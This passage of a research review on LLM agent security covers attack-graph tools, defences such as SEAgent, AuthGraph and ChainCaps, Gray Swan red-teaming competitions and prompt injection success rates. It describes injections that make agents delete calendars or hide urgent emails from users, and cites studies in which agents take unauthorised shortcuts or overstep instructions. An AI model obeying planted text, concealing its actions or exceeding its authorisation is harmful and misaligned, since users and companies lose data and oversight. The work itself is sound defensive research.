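Researchers have since worked on several of these weaknesses, mostly without building on ATAG. ATAG takes its model of an application from a description that may be incomplete. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the application's source code to identify its agents, the tools and memory they use, and where they hand work to one another. If a tool needs human approval, AgentFlow's graph includes the approval as a step before the tool.

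AgentFlow records everything the code permits, because the code doesn't determine what a language model will do. Like MulVAL, it therefore tends to include paths that may never occur. Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 programs and found 238 in which text in a prompt might influence what an agent passes to a sensitive tool. AgentFlow works only on programs written with one of five common frameworks, and excludes agents built with little or no code.

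MulVAL's engine is also still used, sometimes for AI agents that attack systems. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) uses the engine unchanged to build attack graphs for agents that carry out penetration tests.

### Running the paths on the real agent

*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards proper validation. Its program builds a graph of an agent's code, possible weaknesses and safeguards, and uses it to derive paths to sensitive operations from places where outsiders can supply text. It then tries each path on the real agent in a test environment.

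AgentLens derived 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in five open-source coding agents. The results varied a lot between agents. Goose had 12 paths and 12 confirmed vulnerabilities, while Aider had 19 paths and eight confirmed vulnerabilities. A path that failed the test might still work with a different input, but an administrator would know to repair the confirmed paths first.

Lv and colleagues also checked how much the results depended on chance by keeping Aider's graph fixed and generating new test inputs five times. Each round confirmed seven or eight vulnerabilities, so the graph seems to have kept the search fairly consistent despite the variation in the language models.

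OpenClaw, another open-source agent, had 20 known vulnerabilities suitable for estimating what AgentLens misses. AgentLens found 15 of them and reported no false ones. The language model it uses found at most two on its own. Although some of the vulnerabilities may have been in the model's training data, this is the kind of evidence that ATAG lacks. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain in the five coding agents.

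AgentLens looks mainly for weaknesses in how developers built an agent. It might find that an agent can be led to read files outside its workspace, but the contents of those files depend on where a company installs the agent and which account it runs under.

### An inventory of an agent's authority

That information has to come from an inventory of the installed agent. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard format for such an inventory, modelled on the *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a program. The format records each agent's tools and their permissions, the scope of its credentials, what it remembers, which actions need approval, which other agents it can delegate to, and what it logs. ATAG's facts omit most of these details.

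Dutta and Moharir used the format to inventory 13 open-source agents. Seven were highly autonomous and had powerful tools. They then made 33 changes to the inventories, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their program detected and correctly classified all 33. This was an easy test, because every change was to a field that the format records, and the program only had to compare two versions of a file. The program is still useful, because someone can give an agent a new tool without changing its language model or code, and a company might otherwise not notice.

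Dutta and Moharir also report that the format shows every category of risk in their study, while an ordinary software inventory shows 10.5%. This result has the same weakness as ATAG's validation, because they chose both the risks and the format's fields. Their risk scores are also rough, since a second formula ranked the agents in a similar order but put only 46% of them in the same risk band.

The study included no live attacks, and the inventory is only as accurate as the people who fill it in.

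Even an accurate inventory doesn't record what an agent does with its access. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, point out that a file deletion looks the same in an ordinary log whether the agent was following its user's request or something planted in its memory. They connect the inventory to a record of what the agent read, decided and did on a particular occasion. An investigator can use the combined graph to trace an attack back to its source, but only after the agent has acted.

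## Permitted tool calls that add up to a forbidden result

An inventory can record what each of an agent's tools may do, but the agent can still cause harm by combining tools that are harmless separately. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing an executive summary. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each of the four calls, and nobody is attacking it. But the result violates company policy, because the email contains salary data meant for internal use.

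*ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent is allowed to query a database and to update a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the agent does both in that order, database records can end up on an outside service.

### Semantic privilege escalation

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* calls this *semantic privilege escalation*. It occurs when an agent makes a series of tool calls for which:

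effect(a₁ ∘ a₂ ∘ … ∘ aₙ) exceeds the intended authorisation scope, although effect(aᵢ) is authorised for every i

- aᵢ is one tool call, and n is the number of calls. In the salary example n is 4, and a₁ is reading the spreadsheet.
- ∘ joins the calls into a sequence, in which later calls can use the results of earlier ones.
- effect(…) is what a call, or a whole sequence, brings about.
- The intended authorisation scope is everything that somebody meant to allow.

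The definition doesn't specify whose intention counts. The employee who asked for the summary may have been happy for it to include salaries, while the company was not.

In the salary example, the agent keeps the same identity and permissions throughout, and only the data moves. The order of the calls therefore matters, because an email sent before the agent opened the spreadsheet would have been harmless. In the chains that BloodHound finds, by contrast, an attacker gains control of one account after another. The example also differs from escalation through a software flaw, which a patch can stop, such as when a user of a shared computer exploits a bug in the operating system to become its administrator. The salary example involves no such bug, so there is nothing to patch.

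Bishop's take-grant rules would flag this agent, but they would also flag every other assistant that can read confidential files and send mail, and companies want many such assistants. It is harder to tell a forbidden sequence of calls from an ordinary one while the agent is working, and a program that checks each call separately can't do this.

### Judging a sequence by the labels on its tools

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, use a stricter definition. They count a call as privilege escalation if it falls outside the minimal set needed to fulfil the request, even if it is the right call with the wrong arguments. Since nobody knows this set in advance, their program, SEAgent, relies on labels and policies instead. SEAgent is a form of *mandatory access control*, in which central rules apply to every program, whatever its user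 prefers.

SEAgent draws a graph of each round of work, from the user's request until the agent stops calling tools. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and an arrow means that information passed from one to another. Each tool has five labels:

| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What the tool acts on | Local, external or physical |
| Type of action | Read, write or execute |
| Sensitivity of the action | Low, moderate or high |
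| Integrity of the output | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Privacy of the output | General or personal |

Before each tool call, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies. A policy describes a path and the labels along it, and tells SEAgent to allow the call, block it or ask the user. Ji and colleagues tested four policies, all of which block calls:

- Unfiltered text from an external tool must not lead to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity.
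- Highly sensitive personal data must not lead to an email.
- Unfiltered content from a database must not lead to any action above low sensitivity.
- An unverified agent must not cause such an action, either directly or through another agent.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a new text message that contains a planted instruction to uninstall an app. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent, which manages the phone's settings and tries to uninstall the app. SEAgent finds a path from the message to the uninstall tool and blocks the call.

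If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call. The email policy would stop the salary summary if someone had labelled the file-reading tool as handling highly sensitive personal data. But the label applies to the tool, not to individual files, so the policy would also stop the agent from emailing a harmless file such as the canteen menu, unless an administrator wrote a narrower rule that checked file names. And if the agent skipped the web search and posted the salaries in a chat channel, none of the four policies would apply.

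SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's context after each round. If it kept the graph, an earlier web search could make a later, unrelated request look like an attack. Clearing the graph but not the context could let a planted instruction survive with no record of where it came from. When an agent needs information from an earlier round, a memory module restores it and its arrows in the graph.

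### What SEAgent stopped and what it cost

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of prompt injection attacks. On AgentDojo, the set of simulated settings that CAISI also used, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 39.1% of the time. On InjecAgent, which they extended with attacks through planted database content, the rate ranged from 7% to 80% depending on the type of attack. No attack in either collection succeeded when the agent was protected by SEAgent. They had no large benchmark for attacks by one agent on another, so they showed only that SEAgent blocks one example, in which a malicious search agent sends another agent a request to unlock the front door.

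The zeros are less impressive than they look because they depend on accurate tool labels, which a language model produced for both collections and people corrected. Both collections are also older than SEAgent, so nobody had designed their attacks to avoid its policies. An attacker wouldn't benefit from more persuasive wording, because SEAgent ignores wording, but would benefit from finding a path that no policy covers.

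Ji and colleagues measured lost work with API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks. SEAgent wrongly blocked only two, both of which involved three or more tools. In each, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would again allow the kind of attack the policy is meant to stop.

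In a second version of the test, with the memory module switched on, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, a difference Ji and colleagues call modest. On tasks with two tools, the share fell much further, from 74.4% to 50.0%, but an improvement on longer tasks partly offset this. In a separate trial, the checks took a few thousandths of a second.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

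Ji and colleagues assume that agents "do not escalate privileges unless prompted by external adversarial input". By their definition, this means agents never make an unnecessary call unless an attacker is involved. Later experiments contradict this assumption.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their instructions. Agents using four recent models overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of a job (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious text (17.6%). These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use, because every task was designed to put some pressure on the agent.

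In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. The most capable models exceeded their authorisation in 43% to 61% of runs, although 86% of the tasks analysed were completed without doing so in at least one run. An ordinary error can trigger this behaviour. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents were much more likely to choose an unnecessarily powerful tool after other tools had failed.

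SEAgent can still block some of this behaviour, because it checks the path regardless of the agent's reason for taking it. But three of its four policies apply only if unfiltered text or an unverified agent is involved. They also don't depend on what the user asked for. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Emily asks her agent to suggest emails to delete, and it deletes some itself. If her mail tool is labelled "external" and "unfiltered", SEAgent would block the deletion, but it would also do so if Emily had asked for it.

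### Comparing each call with what the task authorises

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, start from the user's request. Their program, AuthGraph, builds one graph of what the task authorises and another of what the agent did, then compares the two.

A language model called the planner writes the authorisation graph. It receives only the request and the list of tools, so text planted in an email or web page can't influence it. The planner lists the expected calls and specifies where each security-critical argument may come from, such as the user's own words or the output of a particular tool. A second model builds the other graph from the agent's run, recording where the agent got its information. Planted text can mislead this model, so AuthGraph checks the origin of arguments against the tools' original output instead of relying on the model's record.

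For example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to a calendar. An attacker has altered a hotel listing to recommend a fake flight code and a web page.

| The agent's call | In the plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights and hotels | Yes | Allowed |
| Check the calendar | No | Allowed as a reasonable extra step |
| Open the attacker's web page | No | Blocked as unrelated to the task |
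| Book a flight with the fake code | Yes | Blocked because the code came from the hotel search |

An ordinary permission check would miss the last of these, because the agent is allowed to book flights and the task requires it to. AuthGraph catches it because the plan specifies that the flight code must come from the flight search.

AuthGraph uses ordinary code for the clearest cases. Once the agent has completed the plan, the code blocks any call to a tool outside the authorised set. Before then, a language model judges whether an unplanned call is a reasonable extra step. To check an argument in a call, AuthGraph first searches the permitted source's output for the exact value, and uses a language model only if it finds no match.

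Some tasks, such as replying to whichever emails are urgent, cannot be fully planned in advance. For these tasks, AuthGraph's planner may read what the agent has found and extend the plan, using only tools from a list it made at the start. This makes AuthGraph more useful, but it also lets planted text reach the planner.

Wang, Li and Tian tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a collection of more open-ended tasks. The table gives percentages without and with AuthGraph:

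| Test and model | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40 → 1 | 79 → 76 | 54 → 58 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 17 → 1 | 73 → 69 | 43 → 44 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39 → 2 | 53 → 51 | 55 → 47 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 52 → 2 | 50 → 37 | 38 → 31 |

AuthGraph only slightly reduces the number of tasks completed in most rows, but on AgentDyn the agent with the smaller model completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did without the defence. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may respond differently. Another defence, CaMeL, stopped every attack on AgentDyn but also kept agents from completing any of the tasks, probably because its restrictions on data were too rigid for open-ended work. AuthGraph nearly doubles the running time and uses about four times as much text.

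### When the user trusts the wrong source

AuthGraph can't detect an attack on a source that the plan permits. If someone tampers with the flight search itself, a fake flight code will pass the check.

Wang, Li and Tian also left some missed attacks out of their results. In one example, a user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository, using the address in a certain file. An attacker changes the file, and the agent invites the attacker instead. The tools and sources in AuthGraph's view are the same as in a legitimate run. The researchers argue that the agent stayed within its authority because the user chose to trust the file.

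Ji and colleagues count an almost identical case as a successful attack. A homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message, and planted text replaces her ID with someone else's. Counting this as an attack is more useful to a company, because an outsider gets in whether or not the agent exceeded its authority. About 40% of AgentDyn's tasks involve this kind of trust, although it led to a missed attack in only two of 60 samples. If those samples are typical, counting the two would raise the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 2% to about 5%.

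AuthGraph would probably also allow the salary email. Reading the spreadsheet and sending the summary are both part of the task, and the text of the email comes from the expected sources. The company's policy on salaries appears in neither the request nor the list of tools. SEAgent, by contrast, can enforce a company's policy but doesn't take the request into account.

### Why it is hard to list forbidden sequences in advance

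A simple program could block every forbidden sequence of tool calls if a company could list them all before installing an agent, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) uses a catalogue of 32 tools, which gives 992 possible sequences of two different tools and 29,760 of three. An agent can also use the same tool repeatedly, so there are 32¹⁰ possible sequences of ten calls, or more than a quadrillion.

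Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft give each tool a policy that specifies how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data outside the company, so they don't have to list sequences of calls. Their program combines the policies of all the tools in a session and keeps the strictest requirement of each kind. It has to check all the tools together because checking pairs can miss a conflict. For example, if three tools can each run in two of three network zones, every pair may share a zone even though no zone allows all three.

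The 32 tools share only 16 policies, so the program can check every small combination in advance. Its default mode blocks 79.2% of pairs of policies and 95.5% of sets of three. A looser mode blocks 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of sets of three. In both modes, the email tool's policy conflicts with every other policy, so an agent that reads the company wiki can't send an email in the same session. Schneider and colleagues counted blocked combinations rather than blocked tasks, so we don't know how much useful work either mode would prevent.

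Another way to shorten the list is to start from a dangerous result and work backwards. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) started with tools that can do things like run code, and traced which other tools could supply their input. It extracted 2,388 candidate sequences from 998 tools in 20 applications and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which required more than one tool. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorted tools by what they can do and identified 5,666 of 12,230 as potentially risky because they take in outside content, read private data or reach the network. An administrator could use such a classification to find agents that can do all three, without listing any sequences.

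These methods suit results that would be dangerous at almost any company, such as running a stranger's code, but whether an email is forbidden depends on its contents. An agent makes the same two calls when it reads and emails the canteen menu as when it reads and emails the salaries. Only the arguments differ, and they can be any text, so no list of tool names can separate the two cases. Searching outgoing mail for figures from the spreadsheet would also be unreliable, because a summary may express them in other words. Schneider and colleagues add a second check that tracks the sensitivity of what an agent actually reads. They call the range of possible inputs "almost unbounded" and demonstrate the check on only three scenarios.

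ChainCaps, a program by Jiang and colleagues, gives each piece of data a list of places it may go. When an agent combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them may go. If the salaries may appear on the user's screen but not in an email, a summary that uses them may not be emailed either. Like MulVAL's rules for single attack steps, these lists cover sequences that nobody has thought of.

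On 56 attack tasks with five models, ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from 25–68% to less than 5%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of 26 ordinary tasks. But these results depend on accurate descriptions of each tool. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts had written the descriptions. With naive descriptions, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks, and the agents completed half as many ordinary tasks.

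Someone also has to state what the user intended, and requests are often vague. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that the specificity of a request was the best predictor of how much unnecessary private data an agent retrieved. An agent that is unsure can ask the user. In the experiment based on documented cases, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, although more cautious agents may have been both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. Asking establishes only what the user wants. An employee who wanted the salaries in the email would agree to include them, so the company also has to state its own rules.

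## Red-teaming competitions against agents in simulated workplaces

A company can write its own rules into an agent's instructions, such as a ban on salary data in emails, but a persistent attacker may still get the agent to break them. To find out how much effort this takes, the security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people compete for prize money by attacking agents in simulated workplaces.

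*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in spring 2025 against agents built on 22 language models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later one against 13 models. In both competitions, participants successfully attacked every model.

### How the workplaces are simulated

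In one of the 2025 scenarios, the agent is a clerk with access to the medical records of 100 patients. Its instructions identify the patient it is talking to and forbid it to look up or reveal anyone else's record. The participant plays that patient and succeeds by obtaining another patient's information.

This is a *direct* attack, because the participant talks to the agent. In an *indirect* attack, the participant controls only something the agent reads. For example, a calendar assistant searches for local sports events for its user, and the participant writes the description of one event in the results. The participant tries to make the assistant delete everything in the user's calendar for 2025. The assistant has a tool for deleting calendar events because users sometimes ask it to delete them.

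The language models are real, but the data and most of the tools are simulated. When an office agent in the later competition calls a tool, either another language model generates the reply or software returns a prepared one. The coding agents work in somewhat more realistic environments, which include copies of real open-source projects and conversations based on actual coding sessions.

### The spring 2025 competition

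The competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sponsored it together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI models break their policies. They made about 1.8 million attempts in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its policy repeatedly in every kind of scenario.

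Success rates for individual models ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, according to Gray Swan. The type of attack made a larger difference, as these average rates from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* show:

| What the agent did | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
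| All scenarios | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The averages are hard to reconcile with the totals, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. The paper calculates its rates per user session, which may partly explain the gap. The table is therefore better for comparing the two types of attack than for estimating how often either works. The comparison is worrying for companies because an outsider can attempt an indirect attack without an account on the company's systems.

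Ordinary code checked the attempts where success meant the agent making a particular tool call, such as changing another user's record. Where success depended on what the agent wrote, three language models voted on whether the attempt had succeeded. Participants could appeal against a rejection, first to a stronger model and then to a person at AISI.

The judges made some mistakes in the participants' favour. One agent's instructions forbade it to speak French, and a participant got it to repeat "week-end", which is also a French word, 100 times. Another agent sold insulin under a legal limit of $35 a vial. To succeed, participants had to make it overcharge knowingly, but one convinced it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated and so worth ten times as much. The automated judge accepted this, which was wrong under the competition's rules, though the agent's belief would matter little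 to a real company that had sold insulin at $350 a vial. Nobody had a reason to appeal against a success, so these errors were more likely to go uncorrected than wrongful rejections.

Zou and colleagues then used a stricter judge to select 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark, called Agent Red Teaming (ART), and ran them on 19 models. One attack per scenario broke the policy in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

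### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

The later competition covered only indirect attacks and added a second condition for success. Besides carrying out the attacker's action, the agent had to give its user a final answer that didn't reveal it. Dziemian and colleagues argue that concealed attacks are the realistic danger, because most people read an agent's answer and not the long record of its tool calls.

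In one scenario, a user asks an agent for a summary of urgent emails. The participant writes the text of a marketing email in the same inbox to try to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. If this works, the user sees nothing unusual in the summary and misses the deadline.

Code checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. The answer had to score above 7 on each criterion. Most of the 41 scenarios used both checks, but seven used only the first, so in those the attack didn't have to stay hidden.

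The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with office-type tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

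These percentages depend on how participants used their attempts. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attacks. The rest count as failures, including any rough experiments they didn't expect to work. More careful participants might have produced a higher success rate against the same models.

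Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models performed best. Favouritism is an unlikely explanation, because the website gave the models random names and participants didn't know which one they were attacking. Differences in effort probably don't explain it either, since most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers.

Neither competition found a strong relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. In the later one, the correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science exam was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar exam scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more than capability.

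### How far attacks transfer

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten weaker models almost never worked on robust ones, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

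The 2025 results showed the same pattern. They also showed that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. So when a company uses one agent to check another, a text that fools the agent doing the work may well fool the checker too, even if the two run on models from different developers.

Some attacks also work in very different workplaces. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks using a template that presents the agent's situation as a simulation. Between them, these attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that in another competition, the trick that got a false approval past an expenses agent also inflated an order placed by a supply agent.

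Many successes can therefore come from a few weaknesses. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) makes this point about red-teaming in general, and reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. The 8,648 successes are good evidence that every model is vulnerable, but they are not a count of separate weaknesses.

One success does not mean that an attack works reliably. Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on that model. They ran each attack only once per model because of the volume, and acknowledge that several runs would have given steadier results.

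### New attacks and repeated attempts

Participants in these competitions can study each failure and change their approach, which can make their attacks much more effective. In earlier experiments by CAISI, in January 2025, new attacks raised the success rate against one model from 11% to 81%. The red-teamers developed those attacks on one set of office tasks and measured them on another, so the improvement wasn't limited to the tasks used in development. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated bank, travel agency and chat workspace. CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without knowing much about the environment they attack.

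Even an attacker who never improves can keep trying. For the 0.5% success rate of Opus 4.5, the earlier formula for K independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, gives:

| Attempts | Calculation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.995 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ | 39% |
| 500 | 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ | 92% |

Someone who sent an agent one email a minute would make 500 attempts in a little over eight hours, provided that nobody noticed.

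But attempts usually aren't independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Opus 4.5's results on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, at different numbers of attempts. The middle column shows the formula's prediction based on the success rate for one attempt.

| Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
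| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely reason is that an average rate mixes easy targets with hard ones. Suppose an attack works half the time in 10 of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 90. It succeeds in 5% of single attempts, so the formula predicts success within ten attempts in 40% of scenarios. But the attacker can succeed in at most 10% of them, however many attempts they make.

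CAISI's trial of repeated attempts shows the same effect. The average success rate rose from 57% to only 80% over 25 attempts, whereas the formula gives almost exactly 100%. Success rates varied greatly among the trial's five harmful tasks. The agent often ran a malicious program when told to, but seldom completed an elaborate theft of the user's files. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately, since an attack that rarely works can still do the most damage.

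The formula can also give too low an estimate, because it assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. In the later competition, successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply once participants found a template that worked widely. Attempts against different companies are also linked. If the companies run similar agents on the same model, a text that works at one may well work at many of the others, so a 0.5% success rate doesn't mean that an attacker will get into one company in 200.

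Measuring resistance to repeated attacks is safer than calculating it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses an adaptive attacker and a suitable measure, the share of scenarios in which none of the first k attempts succeeds.

### Success rates for current models

Developers have made much progress since the competitions. Anthropic, Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI have built a newer benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. TechFeed reported in August 2026 that it replaces ART because Claude models had come close to a perfect score on the older test. The first two rows of the table are from this benchmark. The browser result is from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the figure for OpenAI's model is from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

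| Model | Test | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% with one attempt, 5.5% with 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% with one attempt, 2.0% with 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks | 2.9% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison of agents. A company needs agents that can both resist text planted by outsiders and refuse requests from dishonest employees, which are separate abilities.

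The table can't show whether Opus 5 is safer than GPT-6 Sol, because the two developers used different tests. Results on a single test can also vary with the scoring method. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average when a language model judged them and 15.4% when fixed rules did. It also found that newer or more capable models weren't consistently safer. When the language model was the judge, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

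An agent's setting can affect its resistance to attack as much as the model does. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. With additional safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded within 200 attempts. A company that relied on the coding result when buying a desktop assistant would have seriously underestimated the risk.

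A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence of how an agent will handle attacks that nobody has tried yet. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of an automatic approval mode in its coding agent, Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a new attack that succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

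In this respect, a benchmark score is like a clean report from a vulnerability scanner. Developers may also have an advantage on the newer benchmark because Gray Swan gives each developer the competition attacks against that developer's models for research. Later models may therefore have learned to resist similar attacks.

New tests will presumably keep appearing as models get better at the old ones. The security company PromptArmor now offers one based on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* calls it the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though the company has an interest in finding weaknesses that others miss. Some developers now use Gray Swan's tests when preparing models for release. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists several of them, including a public bug bounty, among its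 outside evaluations.

### What the scenarios leave out

The simulated clinic has no real credentials. The clerk's tool accepts any patient's number, and the only safeguard is a sentence in the agent's instructions against using it for other patients. At a real clinic, the tool might sign in with the patient's own credential, and the database would then reject a hijacked agent's request for another patient's record. The tool could just as well sign in with an account that can open every record. The competition counts the forbidden call as a success regardless of which account a real clinic's tool would use, so it can't show whether a particular clinic's records are at risk.

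The simulated agents also have no inherited permissions, so each can do only what its list of tools allows. A real agent may act with its maker's credentials, or have permissions from a blueprint that don't appear on its own record. Participants couldn't find attack routes that relied on inherited permissions because the scenario didn't include any.

Links between company systems are missing as well. Each scenario in the later competition ends after a single turn. The agent may call several tools during that turn, but the attacker can't respond to what happens. If a coding agent adds a back door to a program, the participant has won. In a company, that might be the first step of a longer attack, since the altered program could run on a server that holds credentials for other systems. An administrator could use a competition result as the likelihood of one step in an attack graph, but would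 have to find the other steps elsewhere.

Some of the competition's simplifications make the agents look more vulnerable than they would be in practice. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to discover or guess these things. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters that many of them put around their models, and most models ran without the extra reasoning they can do before answering. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. The bound doesn't cover the amount of damage, which depends on what the agent can reach.

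### Why controlled scenarios are still useful

An advantage of the artificial surroundings is that they make models comparable. If one company's agent leaks data and another's doesn't, the cause might be the model, the tools or the permissions. When every model faces the same task with the same tools, the main difference is the model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt.

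The competition's results support broad comparisons between models. When Dziemian and colleagues gave every model the same set of attacks after the competition, the Claude models were again the most robust, and open-weight models and Amazon's Nova models were again among the weaker ones. The order of the weaker models changed, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the worst by a wide margin in the competition, but in the reruns it resisted attacks better than Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier.

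Much of Gemini's poor result came from scenarios in which it operated a screen, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.9% when it used ordinary tools. The second figure is more relevant to a company whose agents never operate a screen, but the company would also have to test its own agent with the permissions the agent will have.

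## The US government's red-teaming of ChatGPT Agent

Gray Swan's participants attacked agents whose tools were simulated, so they couldn't exploit flaws in the software that connects an agent to real systems. In July 2025, CAISI looked for such flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released that month. CAISI's team combined two software flaws with prompt injection in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

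### The product and CAISI's access to it

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, lists the agent's main tools: a browser on a remote computer, a terminal for running code with limited network access, and connectors to outside sources such as Google Drive. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, the remote computer is a virtual machine that OpenAI hosts, so the agent doesn't work directly on the user's laptop.

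Users can log in to websites during a session and let the agent act there on their behalf, so the agent's effective permissions change from one session to the next. If the user has logged in only to a newspaper's site, a hijacked agent can do little harm there, but with access to the company's payroll site it might be able to redirect somebody's salary.

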